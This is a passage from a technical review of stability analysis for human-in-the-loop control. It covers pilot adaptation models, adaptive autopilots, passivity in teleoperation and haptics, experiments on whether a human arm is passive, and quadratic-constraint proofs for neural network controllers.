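Barragan (2023), in *Modeling the Human Operator's Detection of a Change in Controlled Element Dynamics*, tested the general idea on fifteen people who could see both target and output. For a change from roughly 1/s to roughly 1/s², a threshold on the tracking error classified 88.9 per cent of cases correctly. For the opposite change, a threshold on the acceleration of the output was correct in 99.4 per cent of cases. The difference makes sense because the old control law lets the error build up when the plant becomes sluggish, but when the plant becomes more responsive, the sharp stick movements that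 suited the old plant jerk the output about. Neither model gives a good estimate of detection time, the most important number for a stability analysis. Allen and colleagues' range of half a second to three seconds remains a rough guide.

If operators wait for an unusually large error before adapting, they start from a state well outside the normal range. An analysis of a sudden failure should therefore determine whether the new loop's region of attraction includes errors of perhaps four standard deviations.

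### Fitting a model that changes with time

The spectral methods described earlier need minutes of steady behaviour. A five-second window holds less than one full cycle of any component slower than 1.26 radians per second, so it cannot resolve the low frequencies at all. Researchers who want to follow the adaptation itself usually fit a simple law in the time domain:

u(t) = K_e(t) · e(t − τ) + K_r(t) · ė(t − τ) + remnant,

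where ė is the rate of change of the error. Each sample provides one equation for two unknown gains, so the method needs an assumption about how fast the gains can drift. A Kalman filter can supply it. Here the filter estimates the person's gains instead of the plant's state. At each sample it predicts the stick position from the current gains, compares the prediction with the recording, and corrects the gains in proportion to the difference. Other methods use short overlapping windows, wavelets, or least-squares fits that gradually discount old data.

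In three runs with the plant change above, Mulder and colleagues found that K_e dropped and K_r rose, as the new plant requires. The gains lagged behind the theoretical optimum, varied a good deal between runs, and sometimes changed while the plant was constant. Some of this may come from the filter. If it is tuned for slow drift, its estimates lag behind a person who adapts quickly, and if it is tuned for fast drift, they follow the remnant. The plant change was also gradual, taking about nine seconds to go from 10 to 90 per cent, so these runs provide little evidence about a sudden failure.

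Learning is much slower. When 24 novices practised a tracking task in a simulator, they relied less on visual anticipation and their gains rose over a long series of runs.

In *Human as an Actuator Dynamic Model Identification*, Bonner and Kirchner (2026) look for a pilot model that makes the vehicle move as it did under the person's control, whereas earlier methods look for one that reproduces the person's stick movements. A pilot flew a simulated quadcopter to a marker and stopped there, three times from 10 metres away and three times from 20. The computer recorded the remaining distance 20 times a second for 15 seconds. An optimizer chose six parameters of a linear pilot model, the same for all six runs, to minimize the squared difference between recorded and simulated distance. The solution had to satisfy the equations of both pilot and vehicle at every sample, respect the stick's limits,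 and keep the pilot model stable on its own.

In one comparison, a pilot model fitted to recorded stick movements never brought the vehicle to the marker, while a model fitted to the vehicle's response did. The first model failed because fitting to recorded stick movements doesn't account for feedback. A small error in the predicted stick position changes the vehicle's path, which changes the pilot model's next input.

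Even so, a good fit to the response does not establish stability. The published pilot model is

H = (−0.0575s² + 0.0052s − 0.0005) / (s³ + 1.0164s² + 1.2477s + 0.2454).

Near hover, the quadcopter's position responds to the stick roughly as c/s², where the sign of c depends on which direction of pitch is taken as positive. The two lowest coefficients of the closed-loop polynomial are then −0.0005c and 0.0052c. These have opposite signs for any c, so part of the loop's response does not decay. For a full stick deflection of 45 degrees, and the sign of c that moves the vehicle towards the marker, this part takes about half a minute to grow by a factor of e. The recordings are only half that long, so the fit could not have revealed the growth. Bonner and Kirchner constrained the pilot model to be stable, but not the loop. They also assumed that the pilot's parameters stay constant, so their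 method cannot follow adaptation.

### When the autopilot adapts too

Some autopilots change their own gains in flight to cope with damage or uncertainty about the aircraft's dynamics. In model reference adaptive control, the designer specifies how an ideal aircraft would respond to a command (the reference model), and the autopilot adjusts itself until the real aircraft matches. Engineers use a Lyapunov function to prove that this works. Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues (2018), in *Stability limit of human-in-the-loop model reference adaptive control architectures*, explain why the proof doesn't cover the case where a person gives the commands.

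One state variable is enough to see the problem. Let the plant be dx/dt = wx + u with w unknown, let c be the person's command, and let the reference model be

dx_r/dt = a(c − x_r).

The autopilot keeps an estimate ŵ of w and applies

u = a(c − x) − ŵx, with dŵ/dt = γx(x − x_r),

where γ is a learning rate. Write z = x − x_r for the gap between the aircraft and the reference model. Then dz/dt = −az − (ŵ − w)x. Taking V = ½z² + (ŵ − w)²/(2γ), the terms with the unknown w cancel and leave

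dV/dt = −az².

V never increases, so the gap and the estimation error stay bounded. But x and x_r could still grow without limit together. The usual proof that the gap also shrinks to zero requires x_r to be bounded, which follows if c is bounded. A designer can assume c is bounded when it comes from a flight plan, but not when a person chooses c by looking at x, because if x swings more widely, c does too.

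The missing piece is a model of the person. Let the person respond to the remaining distance from the target r with gain k and delay τ, so that c = k[r − x(t − τ)]. Since x differs from x_r only by the bounded gap, x_r stays bounded if every solution of

s + a + ake^(−τs) = 0

has a negative real part. With more state variables, Yucelen and colleagues obtain the equation

det(sI − A₀ − A_τ e^(−τs)) = 0,

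in which the matrices A₀ and A_τ contain only the reference model and the person. The unknown parts of the aircraft and the learning rate do not appear. For stability, the analyst can therefore replace the adapting aircraft with its reference model.

In the one-variable case, the loop is stable for every delay if k is below 1. Above 1, the longest permissible delay is

τ* = arccos(−1/k) / [a√(k² − 1)].

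When a = 2 per second, the permissible delay is 0.60 seconds at a gain of 2 and only 0.23 seconds at a gain of 4. Making the autopilot twice as fast, by doubling a, halves the permissible delay.

Yucelen and colleagues prove more generally that a person's steady-state gain must be below 1 for the loop to be stable at every delay. But the aircraft settles where x = c, at x = kr/(1 + k), so a gain below 1 leaves it less than halfway to the target. Someone who keeps correcting until the error is gone has, in effect, an unlimited steady-state gain, so the loop can be stable only if the delay is short.

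### Computed limits for two aircraft

Yucelen and colleagues then computed stability limits for the pitch motion of a Boeing 747 at 40,000 feet, using a pilot model that combines a gain, a lead, a lag and a delay. The loop was stable at every delay with gains of 0.5 and 0.95, but not with a gain of 1.05. For larger gains, stability depended on how strongly the design of the reference model penalized elevator movement. With the penalty set to 10, the loop was stable at a delay of 0.2 seconds but unstable at 0.5 seconds. At a delay of 0.5 seconds, the loop was stable with a gain of 4 but not with a gain of 5. Simulations with the adaptive autopilot switched on matched these predictions.

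In general, the loop was stable for small and large values of the penalty but unstable for values in between, and the unstable range widened as the delay grew. A designer who softens the autopilot to help the pilot could therefore make the loop unstable.

*Modeling, Control and Human-In-The-Loop Stability Analysis of an Elastic Quadrotor* (Eraslan and Yildiz, 2020) applies the same argument to a drone with flexible arms. The operator controls altitude with a gain K_p, a lead time T_p and a delay of 0.2 seconds, and also integrates the error. The loop becomes unstable when T_p is moderately large. It is also unstable in a small, isolated region near K_p = 0.6 and T_p = 0.07 seconds. The operator's nominal gain of 0.59 is close to that region, but the nominal lead time of 0.41 seconds is well away from it. An analyst who tried only a few parameter values could easily miss this region.

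Both calculations leave out the limits of the hardware. When Yucelen and colleagues doubled the uncertainty in the aircraft, stability was unaffected in theory, but the autopilot used larger control movements, which in a real aircraft could reach the rate limits discussed in the previous section. The stick also has limits. Once the pilot holds it against its stops, c cannot grow further, and the runaway in the equations becomes an oscillation of limited size, which is still dangerous. The calculations also include adaptation only by the machine, not by the person.

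### A pilot model that adapts, with a proof

Hess and others have built pilot models that use rules based on expert knowledge to change their gains after a failure. In *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, Tohidi and Yildiz (2020) derive the rules mathematically so that they can prove the loop stable.

One approach treats the pilot as a model reference adaptive controller whose reference model is the closed loop of the crossover model. The pilot predicts the state of the plant and the arm τ seconds ahead from their present state and the commands of the last τ seconds. The command is a weighted sum of the present state, those past commands and the target. Whenever the combined system departs from the reference, the pilot changes each weight at a rate proportional to the departure times the signal that the weight multiplies.

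An ordinary Lyapunov function will not do here, because the next movement depends on commands already on their way through the pilot's nervous system. A Lyapunov–Krasovskii functional adds integrals over the recent past. Tohidi and Yildiz add up the squared departure from the reference, the squared errors in the weights, and integrals of how fast the weights changed during the last τ seconds. The total does not increase as long as

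2τ [ |x(t − τ)|² + |u(t − τ)|² + ∫|u|² ] < q,

where x is now the combined state of arm and plant, u is the pilot's decision, the integral covers the τ seconds before t − τ, and q is a positive number that depends on the reference model. The theorem then says that some positive limit τ* exists, and that for any shorter delay all signals stay bounded and the system converges to the reference.

Tohidi and Yildiz give no value for τ*, which depends on the size of the initial motions and weight errors. Nobody can choose a pilot's delay, so for a person with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the theorem in effect guarantees recovery only if the motion and the commands were small enough to begin with.

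In the experiment, eleven students used a joystick to track a sum of seven sine waves on a laptop. After 70 seconds the plant changed, for instance from 4/(s + 1) to 6/(s + 0.5). The six conditions used three kinds of plant and either sudden or gradual changes. In the condition that Tohidi and Yildiz report in detail, the model's output almost always stayed between the participants' highest and lowest outputs. They also averaged the difference between the model's output and each participant's over the whole run. In that condition the mean of these averages was −0.007, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.032 to 0.019, for a target made of sine waves of amplitude 0.2. In all six conditions they could not reject the hypothesis that the true mean was zero.

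This is weak evidence that people adapt as the model does. The averages include the sign of each difference, so positive and negative differences cancel. The target swings evenly around zero, and so does the output of anyone who follows it even roughly, so almost any model that tracks the target would pass. A test of the adaptation would compare the size of the differences in the seconds after the change.

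The reference model is also an odd target for the model pilot to adapt towards, because its loop is close to oscillation. Tohidi and Yildiz took its crossover frequency, 4.5 radians per second, from curves fitted to published data, and its delay, 0.3 seconds, from their own participants. These values give a phase margin of 13 degrees.

*An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (Habboush and Yildiz, 2022) models an adaptive pilot who commands an adaptive autopilot. The plant's behaviour keeps changing as the autopilot learns, which makes it harder for the pilot to predict. The paper accounts for the limits of the control stick and proves that, if the pilot's reaction delay is short enough, the pilot's adaptation errors stay bounded and converge to a bounded set, which is weaker than convergence to zero.

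### What the proofs assume about people

Both adaptive pilot models assume a constant delay that the pilot knows, but measured delays lengthen when the plant requires anticipation, as it often does after a failure. Both also assume that some set of weights would make the new plant match the reference exactly. Habboush and Yildiz's model further assumes that the pilot knows the aircraft's normal dynamics. Neither model includes remnant.

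The assumption about timing conflicts most directly with the experiments. In the proofs, the weights begin to change as soon as the system departs from the reference, and then change smoothly. The detection experiments suggest that people keep their old control law until the error or the motion is far outside its usual range, and then have to work out what has changed. Until they adapt, the loop combines the new plant with the old control law, and the Lyapunov–Krasovskii argument does not apply.

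## Proving stability from an energy bound on the person

The stability proofs for adaptive pilots require a control law for the person, a known delay and a rule for how the law changes. Engineers who build robots for people to hold usually have none of these. They assume only that the person cannot keep feeding energy into the loop, an idea borrowed from electrical network theory.

### An inequality in place of a model

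A system with input u and output y is passive if there is a constant β such that, for every input and every time T,

∫₀ᵀ u·y dt ≥ −β.

If u is the force on an object and y is the object's velocity, u·y is the power flowing into the object, and its integral over time is the energy the object has absorbed. A passive object can never give back more energy than it has taken in plus an initial store β. Springs, masses and shock absorbers are passive, but a motor plugged into the mains is not. The definition also applies to other inputs and outputs, although "energy" is then only a name for the integral.

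Now connect an agent to a plant, with the target at zero, so that the agent receives e = −y and returns the command u. Suppose that the plant has a stored energy V with dV/dt ≤ u·y, and that the agent is passive. The agent then has an energy account of its own,

S = β + ∫ e·u dt,

which never falls below zero. Adding the two gives

d(V + S)/dt ≤ u·y + e·u = u·y − y·u = 0.

Each side takes in whatever energy the other gives out, so the total energy cannot grow. This total serves as a Lyapunov function for the whole loop, and V can never exceed its starting value by more than β.

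This keeps the motion bounded but does not make it die away. For example, a weight on a frictionless spring consists of two passive parts but oscillates forever. Convergence requires something that dissipates energy, such as a plant with dV/dt ≤ u·y − εy² for some positive ε. The total stored energy then falls whenever the output is nonzero. If the output can remain at zero only when the loop is at its target, the loop converges to the target. This last step uses LaSalle's invariance principle, which also requires that the agent's internal state stays bounded and that its control law does not change with time.

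The bound on V assumes only that the person satisfies the inequality, so the person may be nonlinear, tired or still learning the task. Cowley and Skan objected in 1930 that a pilot could follow too many control laws for one analysis to cover. The inequality covers infinitely many of them, but someone still has to show that the actual person satisfies it.

Reaction delay makes this difficult. A stable linear system is passive exactly when the real part of its transfer function is never negative, so its output never leads or lags its input by more than 90 degrees. If an agent acts as a gain K with a delay τ, the real part of its transfer function is K cos ωτ, which turns negative once ωτ exceeds π/2. For the pilot who controlled the rate plant with a delay of 0.14 seconds, that happens above 11 radians per second. No linear controller with a pure delay is passive, but that pilot's loop had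 a comfortable phase margin, which shows that passivity is sufficient for stability but far from necessary.

The assumption is more plausible for an arm holding a handle, because muscle and bone resist a push immediately, before the brain can respond.

### A robot between two unknowns

In teleoperation, a person moves a local robot by its handle, and a remote robot copies the movement. The forces on the remote robot come back to the person's hand through the handle. The designer knows both robots, their controllers and the link between them, but not the person's arm or the object the remote robot touches.

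At each frequency, the known part obeys two linear equations:

F₁ = Z₁₁v₁ + Z₁₂v₂ and F₂ = Z₂₁v₁ + Z₂₂v₂.

F₁ and v₁ are the force and velocity at the person's end, and F₂ and v₂ are those at the object's end. The coefficients are impedances, complex numbers that give force per unit of velocity. If the remote robot touches an object of impedance z, the impedance at the handle is

Z₁₁ − Z₁₂Z₂₁/(Z₂₂ + z).

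A passive object can have any z whose real part is not negative. As z runs through all these values, the impedance at the handle fills a disc. In Jazayeri, Dyck and Tavakoli, in *Stability Analysis of Teleoperation Systems under Strictly Passive and Non-passive Operator*, the centre of this disc is Z₁₁ − Z₁₂Z₂₁/(2R₂₂) and its radius is |Z₁₂Z₂₁|/(2R₂₂), where R stands for the real part of Z. The handle is passive for every passive object if the whole disc has non-negative real parts. Writing this out gives the criterion that Llewellyn published in 1952:

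R₁₁ ≥ 0, R₂₂ ≥ 0, and 2R₁₁R₂₂ ≥ Re(Z₁₂Z₂₁) + |Z₁₂Z₂₁|.

The inequalities mean that, at every frequency, each end must absorb energy on its own, and the two ends together must have enough damping for the strength of the coupling between them. Z₁₁ and Z₂₂ must also have no unstable poles, and any poles on the imaginary axis must be simple and have positive residues. For linear systems the criterion is exact, so if it fails, some passive arm and some passive object will make the system unstable.

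A slow communication link can violate the criterion. Suppose the link takes T seconds each way, carries velocity out and force back, and the remote robot moves through something that resists like a damper of strength b. The person then feels the resistance to a movement made 2T seconds ago, and the impedance at the handle has a real part of b cos 2ωT. With T = 0.1 seconds, this becomes negative just above 7.9 radians per second, where the handle feeds energy to the hand instead of absorbing it.

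The scattering method, which Anderson and Spong applied to teleoperation in the late 1980s, removes this problem by changing what the link carries. The two ends exchange the mixtures

p = (F + bv)/√(2b) and q = (F − bv)/√(2b),

where b is now a constant that the designer chooses. The power Fv equals ½(p² − q²). With a constant delay, the energy that has entered the link minus the energy that has left it is half the integral of the squared signals still in transit. That can never be negative, so the link is passive however long the delay.

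Zhou, Paik and Atashzar (2025) point out in *Encoding Biomechanical Energy Margin into Passivity-based Synchronization for Networked Telerobotic Systems* that such methods achieve stability partly by altering the remote robot's velocity. As a side effect, the velocity errors add up and the two robots slowly drift apart in position.

### Measuring the energy as it flows

A designer can also check passivity while the machine is running. Hannaford, Ryu and colleagues (2002) did this in *Testing Time Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Enabled Systems* with a haptic device, a robot handle that lets a person feel computer-simulated objects. Stiff walls are among the hardest objects to simulate. The computer updates the wall's force once per millisecond and holds it constant in between, so the force is on average half a millisecond out of date. For a wall of stiffness k and an update interval Δt,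 this delay is roughly equivalent to a negative damper of strength kΔt/2. Their wall had a stiffness of 90,000 newtons per metre, which gives 45 newton-seconds per metre of negative damping.

Their passivity observer keeps a running total of the energy that has flowed into the simulated world,

E(n) = Δt · Σ F(k)v(k).

If the total becomes negative, the passivity controller adds a damping force αv, with

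α = −E(n) / (Δt · v(n)²).

This absorbs exactly the missing energy in one time step. Without the controller, the handle bounced repeatedly when a person pushed it into the simulated wall at 200 millimetres per second. The first two bounces were passive, but the wall then gave out more and more energy. With the controller on, the contact settled after about 13 bounces.

The controller did not act until the eighth bounce, because the energy absorbed in the early bounces offset the energy generated in later ones. Hannaford and colleagues therefore reset the energy total to zero whenever the force stayed below 0.2 newtons for 10 milliseconds, which indicates that the handle is moving freely. With this change, the contact settled after about eight bounces. They warn that the rule may not suit every simulated world.

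The method also worked between two real robots. Without the passivity controller, contact was stable when the remote robot touched a steel wall at 23 millimetres per second, but unstable at 120 millimetres per second. The controller stabilized the faster contact in about seven bounces. However, its output became noisy when the robot slid slowly along a wall, probably because the correcting force, −E/(Δt·v), becomes very large as the velocity approaches zero.

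In all these tests, the observer measured the machine's energy. The guarantee for the whole loop still depends on an assumption about the person.

### Is a person's arm passive?

In 2013 Dyck, Jazayeri and Tavakoli of the University of Alberta tested that assumption in *Is the Human Operator in a Teleoperation System Passive?*, which reports two experiments with one subject each. They seated a 23-year-old man at a robot that moves in a horizontal plane, with his elbow in a sling and a belt around his torso. In one task he relaxed while the robot moved his hand by about 5 millimetres in random directions. In the other he tried to keep his hand on a mark while the robot pushed it with a force of 2 or 5 newtons. For each trial they fitted a model of his arm's inertia, damping and stiffness, then checked whether the model was passive from 0 to 10 hertz.

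In the second experiment, Jazayeri and colleagues added up force times velocity without fitting a model. Their subject, a 29-year-old man, either relaxed or moved the handle to follow a dot that jumped by 5 millimetres. They expressed the result as a surplus or shortage of damping.

| Task | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed arm, fitted model | 5 | passive in all 5 |
| Holding still against 5 N, fitted model | 5 | passive in 3 |
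| Holding still against 2 N, fitted model | 5 | passive in none |
| Relaxed arm, energy total | 5 | surplus of 10.8 ± 0.8 N·s/m |
| Following a dot, energy total | 4 | shortage of 27.2 ± 3.5 N·s/m |

Dyck and colleagues explain why the arm was less passive against the weaker push. For about 150 milliseconds the man cannot react, so the push moves his hand and his arm absorbs energy. He then gives out energy as he forces the handle back to the mark. The 5-newton push moved his hand faster, and in most trials his arm absorbed more energy at first than he later gave out. With the 2-newton push, his arm absorbed less energy than he gave out returning the handle.

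Dyck and colleagues analysed their data in a way that favoured passivity. The fitted stiffness contained a component that pushes the hand sideways, at right angles to its displacement. A hand moving round a closed path in such a force field can give out energy on every lap. In most trials this component was no more than 25 per cent of the ordinary stiffness, and they discarded it as measurement error, although it was consistently under 5 per cent when they measured real springs. They report that if they keep every sideways component above 5 per cent, only two of the 15 trials remain passive, so at least three of the five relaxed trials fail. The direct energy totals are therefore better evidence that a relaxed arm is passive, though only for one man and one kind of disturbance.

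The shortage during voluntary movement is less surprising. Jazayeri and Tavakoli (2015) observe in *Bilateral Teleoperation System Stability with Non-passive and Strictly-Passive Operator or Environment* that if the person, the robots and the object were all passive, nothing could keep the system moving. A person who does any work with the robot has to supply energy.

Whether this threatens stability depends on why the person pushes. Zhou and colleagues split the force on the handle into two parts,

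F = F* − z(v),

where F* is the force the person intends and z(v) is the arm's reaction to the robot's motion. An intended force that doesn't depend on the motion is an outside input, like a moving target, and only the reaction has to be passive. But the man who followed the dot could see his own position and correct it, so part of his voluntary force was feedback. The energy total counts both parts, so 27 newton-seconds per metre may overstate the shortage that matters for stability. The man who held his hand still was doing almost nothing except reacting, which makes his failures the more serious ones.

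### Replacing the assumption with a number

If people are sometimes more than passive and sometimes less, a designer can measure by how much. Let F now be the force that the robot exerts on the hand, so that F·v is the power flowing into the arm. The arm then satisfies

∫ F·v dt ≥ −β + δ ∫ v² dt,

where a positive δ is a surplus of passivity and a negative δ is a shortage. An arm with a shortage of a behaves, for the purposes of the proof, like a passive arm combined with a negative damper of strength a. The designer can count that damper as part of the robot and apply Llewellyn's criterion to what remains. If the shortage is at the second end, the condition becomes

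R₁₁ ≥ 0, R₂₂ ≥ a, and 2R₁₁(R₂₂ − a) ≥ Re(Z₁₂Z₂₁) + |Z₁₂Z₂₁|.

For a surplus, the designer adds δ to R₂₂ instead of subtracting a. Tao and Tavakoli, in *Multilateral Haptic System Stability Analysis*, extend this to shortages at both ends by subtracting each shortage from the R for that end. They also extend it to three connected robots. In their example, a therapist treats a patient at home through a pair of robots, pushing against the patient to build muscle strength, and either person may give out energy.

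The same energy argument applies to the simple feedback loop. If the plant satisfies dV/dt ≤ u·y − εy² and the agent has a shortage of λ, the output decays to zero when ε > λ. An agent that acts as a gain K with any delay has a shortage of at most K, and the plant 1/(s + a) has a surplus of a, so the loop is stable for every delay if K < a. This is the same condition as for the adaptive autopilot in the previous section, where the person's gain had to stay below 1. The length of the delay does not appear in the condition because the method discards that information.

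Jazayeri and Tavakoli tested the modified criterion on two identical robots, each of which pulled the other towards its own position. Let b₁ and b₂ be the robots' own damping, and let k₁, d₁, k₂ and d₂ be the stiffness and damping that the two controllers supply. Llewellyn's criterion then reduces to

b₁b₂ + b₁d₂ + b₂d₁ ≥ (d₁k₂ − k₁d₂)² / (4k₁k₂).

In one run, the right-hand side was 0.17 and the left-hand side 0.07, so the classic criterion could not guarantee stability. But the remote robot was dragging a block of wood across a table, and friction gave it a surplus of 0.74. Adding this to b₂ raises the left-hand side to 1.57, and the run was indeed stable. The classic criterion could not guarantee stability in any of the six runs with this controller, while the modified one correctly separated the five stable runs from the unstable one. The extra freedom was useful because raising k₂ from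 30 to 40 cut the position error between the robots by almost half.

They also tested a shortage by replacing the person with a third robot, which moved the handle back and forth and had a measured shortage of 0.745. For one set of gains, the classic criterion guaranteed stability, but the system was unstable, as the modified criterion had indicated that it could be. They used a robot because a person's arm changes during an experiment. The test therefore supports the formula, but not the harder step of relying on a value measured on a person the day before.

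Zhou and colleagues use a person's surplus to reduce the drift between robots. Before the task, their robot shakes the person's hand in eight directions and measures how much energy the arm absorbs, first with a relaxed grip and then with a tight one. During the task, the controller assumes the arm absorbs at least that much, which allows it to use more energy to realign the robots. In an experiment with two operators and a link delay of about 100 milliseconds, they used a surplus of 6.8 newton-seconds per metre. The robots stayed closely aligned, whereas with an existing passivity controller they drifted steadily apart.

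A surplus also bounds the motion. If everything except the arm is passive and the loop starts without stored energy, the root-mean-square velocity is at most the root-mean-square intended force divided by the surplus. With a surplus of 6.8 newton-seconds per metre, each newton of intended force can cause at most 0.15 metres per second. This is an input-to-state guarantee, but for averages rather than peaks. It depends on the arm continuing to absorb energy as it did during the measurement. The Alberta subject became active when he tried to hold his hand still, which is different from gripping tightly.

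### Passivity of a decision

Many operators never feel a force. They look at a screen and send a command, so there is no physical energy to measure. *Passivity-Based Control of Human-Robotic Networks with Inter-Robot Communication Delays and Experimental Verification* (2017) extends the idea to people who steer a group of robots, using the error the person sees as the input and the velocity the person commands as the output.

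Terunuma, Nakamura and Hatanaka (2026), in *Passivity-based Semi-autonomous Rotational Motion Navigation for Rigid-body Networks*, prove stability when a person turns a group of robots towards a chosen direction, for instance to point their cameras. Each robot also has an automatic controller, which may turn it in any way that leaves the group's average direction unchanged, so the person never has to counteract the controllers. The person's screen shows an imaginary robot called a virtual leader. A coupling of strength k pulls the leader and the group's average direction towards each other.

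The proof is easiest to follow in one dimension. Let m be the group's average, q the leader, r the direction the person wants, and u the command. Then

dm/dt = k(q − m) and dq/dt = k(m − q) + u.

Assume that the person is passive from the error r − q to the command u, and add up three energies:

V = ½(m − r)² + ½(q − r)² + [β + ∫ (r − q)u dt].

In the derivative, the terms with u cancel and leave

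dV/dt = −k(q − m)².

The total falls until the leader and the average coincide. If they remain together, the average is constant by the first equation, so the leader is constant too and the command must be zero. Terunuma and colleagues assume that a person keeps sending a zero command only when the leader points in the desired direction. By LaSalle's principle, the group therefore ends up pointing in that direction.

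In three dimensions, a measure of the angle between two orientations replaces the squared distances. The proof then also requires that the desired direction stay constant and that the person keep the leader's orientation within 90 degrees of the desired one. The person's control law must stay the same over time, which rules out learning.

Terunuma and colleagues then examined whether a person meets the passivity condition. One trained subject wore a virtual-reality headset and turned a hand-held controller to align the leader with a new direction every 15 seconds. The researchers fitted a linear model to the first six alignments and tested it on the next six. The model fitted with k = 3.0 was passive at every frequency, but the same person's model with k = 2.5 was not passive above about 2 radians per second.

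| Coupling k | Fit to the first six alignments | Fit to the next six | Fitted model passive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 69% | 66% | only below about 2 rad/s |
| 3.0 | 78% | 52% | yes |

The passive model was worse at predicting new data, so the evidence for passivity at k = 3.0 is weak. Two choices in the analysis also favour passivity. Terunuma and colleagues removed the time between each change of direction and the subject's first response, reasoning that an operator who chooses the direction would not need it. Their model also has two poles and one zero but no pure delay, so it can be passive at every frequency, unlike a linear model with a reaction delay.

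The failure at k = 2.5 does not show that the loop was unstable either. In the one-dimensional version, the coupling absorbs energy, so the loop can tolerate a shortage of up to kω²/(ω² + k²) at frequency ω, which is 0.98 per second at 2 radians per second. This limit rises with frequency, so a small shortage at high frequencies may be harmless.

The dependence on k is the more important result. The proof holds for any positive k, but the choice affects more than speed. It changes how the leader responds, and the person adapts to that. Cowley and Skan's objection applies here too, since a person who was passive in one loop may not be passive in the next.

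Other work by overlapping groups of researchers allows for a shortage of passivity from the start. Atman, Hatanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Motion Synchronization For Semi-Autonomous Robotic Swarm With A Passivity-Short Human Operator*, prove that a group of robots still reaches its goals when the operator has such a shortage, and demonstrate this in simulation and on real robots. Hatanaka, Mochizuki and colleagues (2024), in *Human Modeling and Passivity Analysis for Semi-Autonomous Multi-Robot Navigation in Three Dimensions*, compare a design that assumes passivity with one that assumes a shortage. Allowing for a shortage may make the operator's task harder. *On Passivity-Shortage of Human Operators for A Class of Semi-autonomous Robotic Swarms* reports user studies in which changing the design's parameters changed what the operator saw, and some setups felt like more work.

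### What passivity costs, and attempts to relax it

A controller that enforces passivity at every instant adds damping whenever the energy total would turn negative. This damping makes a simulated wall feel too soft and a robot that should feel weightless feel heavy. In *Ultimate Passivity*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose letting the total fall below zero for a while, down to a chosen lower limit, as long as it eventually returns. Their controller does nothing until the total reaches the lower limit, then applies strong damping until the total rises to an upper limit.

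They compared it with the passivity controller described above on a simulated wall that a person touched repeatedly for five seconds. The older controller softened the wall at almost every contact. The new one intervened at four of 27 contacts when the lower limit was zero, twice when it was −0.05 joules, and once when it was −0.1 joules.

However, each intervention was harsher. With the −0.1 joule limit and damping of 20 newton-seconds per metre, the correction lasted 0.29 seconds and peaked at 13 newtons. With damping of 100, it lasted 0.02 seconds but peaked at 84 newtons. The application determines whether a rare jolt is better than a constantly soft wall, and Guo and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the limits.

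On a second robot, which measures the person's force and moves in response, the older controller failed. The robot took about 6 milliseconds to carry out a velocity command, so when the person moved suddenly and then stiffened their arm, the calculated damping was out of sync with the force and the robot kept oscillating. The new controller stabilized it by adding a fixed amount of damping and a little virtual mass, which do not have to be recalculated at every step.

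In another test on this robot, Guo and colleagues set the lower limit at −2 joules, so that three short episodes of stiffening caused no intervention. Two joules is enough to accelerate a 1-kilogram object from rest to 2 metres per second, so limiting energy does not necessarily prevent harm.

Their proof still requires some checking of the particular robot and its users, which passivity was supposed to make unnecessary. They assume only that the person's energy cannot change by more than a fixed amount in one time step, not that the person is passive. But they also assume that the strong damping will always bring the total back above zero in a finite time, whatever the person does, and this has to be established for each robot and its users. To guarantee the final state, they allow only a finite number of switches, after which the strong damping stays on permanently.

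The larger loss is the guarantee that two passive systems connected in feedback form a passive system, which lets a designer analyse the robot without a model of the person's arm. Guo and colleagues point out that their weaker property has no such guarantee, so anyone who connects two systems with that property has to analyse the combination from scratch.

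## Proving stability for neural network controllers

The weights of a trained neural network completely specify its control law, so nobody has to measure a describing function or assume that the agent is passive. But stability is hard to prove because the formula for that law is so large, as the first section explained.

Some researchers replace each unit of the network with an inequality, then use algebra to prove stability. Others train a Lyapunov function together with the controller, then use a computer to check the function one small region at a time.

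### An inequality for each unit

The smallest example has one state and one unit. Take the unstable plant dx/dt = 0.5x + u and the network u = −tanh(x). The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth step that rises from −1 to 1 with a slope of 1 at zero, and many networks use it in every unit. The closed loop is

dx/dt = 0.5x − tanh(x).

Near zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so the loop returns to its target. Further out, tanh(x) levels off while the plant's push keeps growing, and the two balance at about x = ±1.92. The region of attraction is the interval between those points. Because this region is easy to see on a graph, the example is a good test for methods meant for networks that can't be plotted.

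Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, bound each unit by two straight lines. A function φ lies in the sector [α, β] if

(φ(v) − αv)(βv − φ(v)) ≥ 0,

which means that its graph runs between the lines through the origin with slopes α and β. For every input, tanh lies in the sector [0, 1]. That is too coarse to be useful here, because the sector also contains φ = 0, a controller that does nothing, and the plant is unstable without control.

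A narrower range of inputs gives a better bound. For inputs between −v̄ and v̄, the lower slope rises to tanh(v̄)/v̄, which is 0.76 for v̄ = 1. With V = ½x², this gives

dV/dt = 0.5x² − x tanh(x) ≤ (0.5 − 0.76)x² = −0.26x².

V decreases, so x stays in the interval from −1 to 1 and the bound continues to hold. Every path that starts in the interval therefore converges to zero.

### From one unit to a matrix inequality

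With several states and many units, a solver has to find the proof. Write w for the output of the unit, so that the sector inequality becomes (w − 0.76x)(x − w) ≥ 0. Adding this nonnegative quantity to dV/dt can only make the total larger. If the total is still negative, dV/dt must be negative too. The total is

x(0.5x − w) + (w − 0.76x)(x − w) = −0.26x² + 0.76xw − w²,

and it is negative for all x and w except when both are zero, because 0.76² is less than 4 × 0.26.

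Yin and colleagues do the same for a linear plant in discrete time, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), and a network with any number of layers. Their Lyapunov function is V = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix still to be found. Unit i has input vᵢ, output wᵢ, slopes αᵢ and βᵢ, and its own multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0. With the target at zero, the condition is

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0.

The command and the inputs to the units depend linearly on x and w, so the left side is a quadratic expression in x and w whose coefficient matrix is linear in P and the multipliers. The condition is therefore a linear matrix inequality, which standard software can solve efficiently. A second matrix inequality keeps the certified region, the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1, inside the range where the slopes are valid. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) describes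 a variant in which V must shrink by a fixed factor at every step, which also gives the speed of convergence.

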